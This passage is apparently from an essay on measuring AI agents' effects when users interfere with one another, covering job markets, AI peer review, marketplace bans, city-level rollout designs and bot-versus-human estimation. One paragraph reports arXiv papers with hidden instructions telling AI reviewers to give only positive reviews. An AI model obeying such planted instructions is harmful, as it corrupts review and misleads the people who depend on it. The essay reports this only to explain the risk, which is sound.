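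Qian and colleagues found a similar narrowing in grants. When an investigator used more AI, their proposal moved 4 to 5 percentile points closer to work the agency had recently funded. To check whether AI had changed only the wording, the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals, so the ideas themselves had probably become more alike.

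Selection could also affect these results, since scientists may turn to AI when they choose a popular topic. But even if AI did cause the narrowing, a trial that counted each scientist's papers would not detect it, because the range of topics is a property of the whole group. Each scientist could move to a good topic and the group could still end up covering fewer topics.

### When AI reviewers help

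Institutions can also use AI to review submissions. In the queue example, 160 submissions arrive each month and the reviewers can handle 100. If AI did a fraction f of the work on each submission, capacity would rise to 100/(1 − f). Capacity would double to 200 if AI did half the work, but at 30% it would reach only 143, and the backlog would still grow by 17 a month. To keep up, the reviewers need AI to do at least 37.5% of the work, or more if faster answers encourage people to send more submissions.

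Software can help most when a claim is easy to test. Many bug reports now include a small program meant to trigger the flaw. An automated system can run the program and, if the flaw doesn't appear, return the report without a person reading it, however well it is written.

Even then, someone has to decide whether the flaw matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with programs to reproduce them. Stenberg reports that 41 described real problems, but that the team classed only five as vulnerabilities and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Many of the reports included suggested patches. A few patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix.

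An institution can also use AI to help find and fix flaws before outsiders report them, which reduces the number of reports instead of speeding up the reading. In curl, AI scans and the team's own follow-up led to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months. The benefit may be limited, because AI tools keep finding obscure combinations of settings that no real user is likely to try.

Grant proposals can't be tested this way, because nobody can run a proposal to see whether the research will succeed. If a funder uses AI to shortlist proposals, applicants can run a similar model on their drafts and revise them until the model rates them highly. When everyone does this, both sides have done extra work and the funder learns little more than before.

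In the funders' data, 20% of applications fell below the old quality threshold in 2018, but only 5% did in 2025. Of every 100 proposals that funders used to receive, 80 went forward. With 57% more proposals and a 5% rejection rate, about 149 would go forward, an increase of 86%. This estimate is rough because the two figures have different starting years, but it shows how better writing can add to the work that higher volume creates.

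Rees and Wilsdon recommend judging applicants' teams and past research instead of their written proposals, with AI helping to compare them. A research record takes longer to improve than a proposal, so this could slow the competition between applicants. But it would also favour people who have already succeeded, a danger RoRI acknowledges. If funders rewarded the number of papers, researchers would have a reason to use AI to write more.

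Some authors are trying to influence AI reviewers. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 papers on arXiv contained hidden instructions to AI systems, such as telling them to give only positive reviews. These authors had some reason to expect AI reviewers. Pangram Labs later classified about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Reviewers who rely on the same model may also overlook the same good paper, just as the two firms that shared a hiring algorithm could overlook the same good applicant.

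### Marketplaces that ban outside agents

An institution can also refuse agents altogether. In February 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to prohibit AI agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay permits them. Amazon took the stronger step of suing the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

Overload is only one possible reason for such rules. A marketplace may worry about fraud or mistaken orders, and it also earns money from adverts that an agent can ignore. eBay has not published figures showing how much each reason mattered.

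The effect is the same for the developer of a shopping agent. Suppose a trial in January 2026 found that the agent saved its users $10 a month on eBay. Even if that estimate was accurate, by March the users could no longer get the saving without eBay's permission or a person reviewing each order.

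## What the cases share and which designs suit an agent release

In all nine cases, comparing users with non-users or testing one agent alone poorly predicts what happens when everyone has an agent. The direction of the error varies by case, and researchers know the global effect much better in some cases than in others.

| Case | How participants affected one another | Who bore the cost | Individual estimate, compared with the global effect | Global effect |
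|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search help in France | Competed for the same jobs | Job seekers without a counsellor | Probably too high | Measured, with a wide margin of error |
| AI-written applications | Made good letters less informative | Able freelancers | Too high | Modelled |
| Fees on Airbnb | Drew guests from one listing to another | Hosts with the higher fee | Too high by about a fifth for bookings, possibly the wrong sign for profit | Measured approximately |
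| Petrol-pricing software | Stopped undercutting one another | Drivers | Too low, about zero for lone adopters | Measured without random assignment |
| Subsidised firms | Lowered the market price | Firms without the subsidy | More than three times too high | Known exactly, in a simulation |
| Bargaining agents | Took better prices from one another | People with the weaker agent | Too high for prices, unclear for deals | Unknown |
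| Agents sharing servers and roads | Made the same choice at the same moment | Most users | Misses the overload | Measured in simulated tasks |
| Trading programs | Sold the same shares together | Everyone who held the shares | Wrong sign | Modelled |
| Bug reports, proposals and papers | Used up reviewers' time | Reviewers and other senders | Too high | Unknown |

When users compete for a fixed number of jobs, bookings or grants, each user's gain shrinks as adoption spreads. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) gives grant-writing workshops and tutoring for college admission as further examples.

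A developer should check whether the total is fixed. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI tools into its sellers' software in 2024. Among smaller sellers, adopting the tools raised monthly sales by 51.6%. Adopters compete with non-adopters, so some of that gain could have been taken from non-adopters. But the product categories where buyers and sellers had lacked the most information also gained more sales, more new sellers and more new products. The researchers conclude that AI expanded these markets rather than only moving sales to adopters. Data from one platform can't show whether some of the extra customers came from shops or other websites.

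The effect of pricing software appeared only where every rival had adopted it. Correlated choices can overload a server even when every average stays the same. The trading programs may be the most misleading case, because their users lost slightly less than non-users but increased everyone's losses.

These differences determine which experiment a developer needs. Varying the treated share can reveal gains that shrink or grow as adoption rises, but if the effect depends on everyone adopting, the share must be at or near 100% in some markets. Overload shows up only in totals. When the harm comes through a price that everyone pays, the developer has to compare whole markets. This is possible with petrol stations, which form many local markets. A large company's shares trade in what is effectively one market, so there the developer has to rely on a simulation.

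### What to simulate first

A developer can run thousands of copies of its own agent without exposing any user to harm. To test a job-application agent, it would give each copy a different person's CV and give all the copies the same vacancies in the same hour. It would count the applications to each vacancy and repeat the run many times. It could then regroup the answers so that each answer in a group comes from a different run, much as Ezaki and colleagues regrouped the random numbers they gave their agents. If the totals vary much more in the original runs than in the regrouped ones, the agents' choices are correlated.

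Testing agents together also matters when they can respond to one another. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues rewarded language-model agents for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had shown that preference on its own.

Simulating the people is harder. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used a language model to simulate 67 past marketing tests at a large online shop. For each test, the model played 1,000 real customers and predicted whether they would click on the old and the new advert. The predicted effects were typically several times too large. They had the right sign 70% of the time. Always guessing that the new advert was better would have been right 57% of the time, and rerunning the real test would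 have matched the original sign only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero don't regard the 70% as clear evidence that the simulation could predict which advert would do better.

Calibration made the estimated effect sizes more accurate. Hut and Masoero had the model predict clicks for a period before each test, then used the difference between predicted and real clicks to correct the later predictions. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 in the 16 tests where they tried it. However, each simulated customer answered alone, so even a well-calibrated version would leave out interference. A developer can learn from a simulation how its agents crowd together, but needs a trial to learn how employers and rival applicants respond.

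### A release across 40 cities

Suppose a developer wants to release a job-application agent in 40 cities. It can't run a good trial alone because it has data only on its own customers. A job board could offer the agent to some of its registered users and also track those who don't get it. A public employment service could do the same with better records of who finds work.

1. The board sorts the cities into four groups of ten with similar populations and unemployment. It avoids pairs of cities with many commuters between them, and analyses remote jobs separately because applicants from every city compete for them.
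2. In each group, chance decides which three cities offer the agent to nobody, which two offer it to 25% of users, which two to 75%, and which three to everyone. This makes 12 cities at 0%, eight at 25%, eight at 75% and 12 at 100%.
3. In the 25% and 75% cities, the board picks at random who gets the offer.
4. The shares stay the same for a year. The board then releases the agent in the remaining cities, also in random order.

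Few companies release a product everywhere on one day, so choosing the order of cities at random may require little change to their plans. If a company instead starts with the most eager cities, it can't separate the agent's effect from the effects of whatever made those cities eager.

The plan resembles the French design, but has fewer intermediate shares and puts more of the cities at 0% and 100%, which makes the main estimates more precise. Baird and colleagues calculate standard errors for a trial with 100 groups of ten people. With the five shares that Crépon and colleagues used in France, the errors are 0.113 standard deviations for the average effect on the treated and 0.120 for the untreated. The best design with a single intermediate share gives errors of 0.097 for both.

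The standard errors in the next table come from Baird and colleagues' approach. The calculation assumes that the board follows 1,000 people in each city, that 40% would find a job within six months without the agent, and that the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same city is 0.005.

| Comparison | What it measures | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People with and without an offer in the same cities, at either 25% or 75% | Treated–untreated gap | 1.3 |
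| People without an offer in the 25% cities, against the 0% cities | Spillover when few have the agent | 1.8 |
| People without an offer in the 75% cities, against the 0% cities | Spillover when most have it | 2.0 |
| People with an offer in the 25% cities, against the 0% cities | Total effect on the treated | 2.0 |
| Everyone in the 100% cities, against the 0% cities | Global effect | 1.5 |

If people offered the agent do 6 points better than others in their city, but the 100% cities do no better than the 0% cities, the agent mostly moves jobs from one applicant to another. If the 100% cities do 6 points better than the 0% cities, employers are probably filling more vacancies. These comparisons measure the effect of offering the agent, so if only half of users accept, the 100% cities show what happens at 50% use.

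The board should record whether each person found a job, what it pays and whether it lasts, both for those who received an offer and for those who did not. It should also follow people outside the trial who compete for the same jobs, which the French researchers could not do. For employers, it should record the number of vacancies, the time spent reading applications, how well new hires do, and the most applications received in one hour.

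The time people need to read agents' work is easy to overlook. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studied AI coding tools at 718 companies. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the companies' output rose by less, because colleagues needed longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. The board should also ask whether employers use AI to screen applications. Baronchelli cites an experiment in which AI assistants favoured AI-written descriptions of products and papers more than human evaluators did. If AI screeners also favour AI-written CVs, people who write their own would lose out even where there are plenty of jobs.

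### When nobody knows which accounts are human

The plan assumes the board knows who its users are. On many platforms, some accounts belong to AI systems posing as people. If a new feature attracts people and puts off bots, its average effect may be close to zero even though its effect on people is large.

Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, propose a way to estimate the effect on people without identifying which accounts are human. They start with a probability that each account is human, which a bot detector might supply. If 1,000 accounts each have a probability of 0.8, about 800 of them will be human, even though we don't know which ones.

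Suppose a feature raises people's activity by 5 and lowers bots' activity by 4, and accounts don't influence one another. In a group that is 80% human, average activity rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. In a group that is 20% human, it changes by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.2. A researcher who knows only each group's makeup and average change has two equations with two unknowns, and can solve them to get 5 and −4.

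Real accounts do influence one another, so the method also models how activity develops over time. Take a large group in which a share q of accounts is human and a share s gets the treatment this round. The researchers fit the group's average activity with

qδ_H + (1 − q)δ_A + [qτ_H + (1 − q)τ_A]s + απ + βν + γπν.

Here δ is the baseline activity of humans (H) or AI accounts (A), and τ is the effect of an account's own treatment. π is the treated share of the whole platform, and ν is its average activity in the previous round. The last three terms are the spillovers.

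The researchers form groups that differ in their likely share of humans and in how often their members got the treatment. They fit the seven coefficients to the groups' averages over all rounds. They set q to 1 to get the outcomes for humans, and use the fitted equation to calculate what would happen if every account were treated and if none were. The difference between these two outcomes is the global effect on people on that platform, with its existing share of bots.

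Overman and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of accounts grows, but only under several assumptions. The probabilities must be right on average. Influence must come from many accounts that each have a small effect, rather than from a few dominant ones. The treated share must change over time. Some groups with many humans must be heavily treated and others lightly treated, and the same must hold for groups with few humans. Each account must also be permanently human or permanently AI, which is a serious limit for a job-application agent because a person and an agent may use the same account.

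The researchers tested the method on a simulated dating forum with 200 accounts. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 100 optimistic "humans" and 100 cynical bots. In each round, an account saw four discussion threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. The treatment replaced one thread with a story about a couple who had met on the site. The researchers treated 20% of accounts, then 50%, then 80%, for four rounds each. To measure the true effects, they also ran the forum with everyone treated and with nobody treated. When everyone was treated, humans replied to or liked 0.505 more threads per round than when nobody was, and bots 0.418 fewer, so the average effect across all accounts was only 0.043.

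| Method | Estimated effect on humans (true value 0.505) |
|---|---|
| New method, detector wrong about 8% of accounts | 0.605 |
| New method, detector wrong about 2% | 0.475 |
| New method, detector wrong about 1% | 0.389 |
| Treated minus untreated, all accounts | −0.022 |
| Treated minus untreated, only accounts that are probably human | −0.028 |

The new method did much better than the simple comparisons, but those don't seem to have failed mainly because identities were hidden. More than 90% of the accounts in the last row were human, so if the story had directly raised the activity of the humans who saw it by 0.5, the comparison should have found an effect of at least 0.4. Treated and untreated humans apparently behaved alike, so the true effect must have come mostly from how the forum changed when everyone saw the story. The fitted equation has the same spillover terms for every group,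 so it can't represent humans and bots responding differently to such a change. The most accurate detector gave the worst estimate. The researchers attribute this to the method's reliance on variation in the groups' composition, which a more accurate detector reduces.

One small simulation in which a language model plays the humans is weak evidence that the method would work on a real platform. Where possible, it is safer to measure an outcome that only people can have, such as a wage in payroll records, because any bots sending applications in the 40 cities won't appear in those records.

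### Extrapolating to full adoption

Many trials, like Demiroglu's simulated ones, stop well short of full adoption, so estimating its effect requires an assumption about the adoption levels they didn't reach. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) assumes that the average outcome follows a simple curve as the treated share rises. Researchers can then fit the curve to the early stages of a release and extend it to full adoption.

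The assumption can fail badly. If each station in the three-station petrol markets gets the software with a probability of one half, average margins rise by 5%. A straight line from zero would then predict a 10% rise at full adoption, when the true rise is 40%. A line through the results at 25% and 75% would do better, giving an effect of about 33%.

Allowing for a curved relationship between the share of people treated and the outcome makes the estimate much noisier. Suppose the average outcome at each share has a standard error of 1 point. Measuring outcomes at 0% and 100% gives a global effect with a standard error of 1.4 points. Extending a straight line from 0% and 50% raises that to 2.8 points, and extending a simple curve through 0%, 25% and 50% raises it to 10.2. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) also describes the variance as prohibitively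 high for curves, especially when few people get the treatment. Treating everyone in a few cities is therefore usually better than treating half the people in all of them.

### Rival agents and changing rules

The developer can't stop people in the 0% cities from using a rival's agent. If 20% of them do, and 70% of people in the 100% cities use some agent, the trial measures the effect of raising use from 20% to 70%. That is still the right effect to measure if the developer is deciding whether to add its agent to the existing market. Baird and colleagues suggest defining effects relative to existing use in such cases. The board should therefore survey people about every agent they use, not just the one on trial.

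A trial that varied several companies' agents independently would reveal more, as the advertising experiment on JD.com did, but someone would have to coordinate it. A job board could coordinate a trial of the agents it admits, and a regulator might coordinate one across several boards. Baronchelli instead expects a few platforms to each control their own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

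People and institutions will also keep adapting. The 40-city trial can measure local responses, such as employers in a 100% city who stop reading cover letters, but not national ones. If the job board reacts to a flood of applications by limiting everyone in the country to ten a week, the limit applies in the 0% cities too, so comparing cities won't show the harm it does. The board should at least record when it changes its rules and why. Keeping a few cities at 0% for a second year would show whether the early results last. In France the effects disappeared within a year, while in the German petrol market they took about a year to begin.

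### Too few cities

The plan's main weakness is that it has too few cities. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. The smallest global effect the plan can detect that reliably is 4.3 points, but the estimated loss among untreated graduates in France was only 2.1. Following 10,000 people in each city instead of 1,000 would lower that minimum only to 4.0 points.

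A switchback trial needs more data when its cities differ in size and every person counts equally. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026) shows that unequal sizes multiply the variance from shocks shared by a whole market by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of market size divided by the mean. In an example with a cv of 1.5, a switchback trial needs 14 times as much data as an ordinary A/B test.

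Forty cities are also few compared with the numbers other papers call for. *Optimized Supergeo Design* (2025) recommends at least 100 to 150 regions for detecting moderate effects. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) calculates that detecting a spillover of 5 percentage points on hospital admissions in an Indian insurance trial would take between 857 and 2,230 groups.

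The easiest improvement is to compare each city with its own past. If earlier figures predict three quarters of the variance between cities, the smallest detectable global effect falls from 4.3 to about 2.7 points. Pankratev finds that predicting shocks to whole markets improves precision more than predicting differences between individuals.

A developer with only a few large regions can still test whether expanding a release further would help. Viviano and Rudder (2020), in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference*, pair similar regions, treat slightly different shares of each, such as 45% and 55%, and divide the difference in average outcomes by the difference in shares. They used this design to test weather forecasts for more than 250,000 farmers in 25 Pakistani counties, most of whom shared such information with others. Offering forecasts to more farmers improved the accuracy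 of farmers' expectations when about half already received them, but made almost no difference at about 70%. Stopping at 70% could save roughly a million dollars a year across Pakistan.

The method depends on the paired regions responding alike. If a factory closure lowers employment by 1 point in one of two cities whose shares of users differ by 10 points, the estimated effect of going from no users to all users is wrong by 10 points.

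### When an ordinary trial is enough

Many products don't need these designs. An agent that sorts its user's photographs takes nothing from anyone else, so an ordinary trial will measure its global effect well.

An ordinary trial can sometimes support a sound decision despite interference. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform where customers book from a limited stock of listings. If a change always affects a customer's chance of booking in the same direction, however many listings are free, the global effect can be zero only if the change does nothing. An ordinary test at the 5% level therefore wrongly finds an effect no more than 5% of the time. The ordinary test is also more likely to detect a real effect than a test that corrects for interference, because interference exaggerates the effect and the correction adds noise.

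The ordinary test can fail badly if the direction of the effect varies, as when an agent books more often when rooms are plentiful but gives up when they are scarce. It also overstates the size of the effect, which matters to a company weighing the benefit against the cost. The reassurance also doesn't apply to the 100 applicants for ten jobs. Employers would have filled all ten jobs anyway, whereas in the booking model some listings would have stayed empty, so helping each customer always produces some extra bookings.
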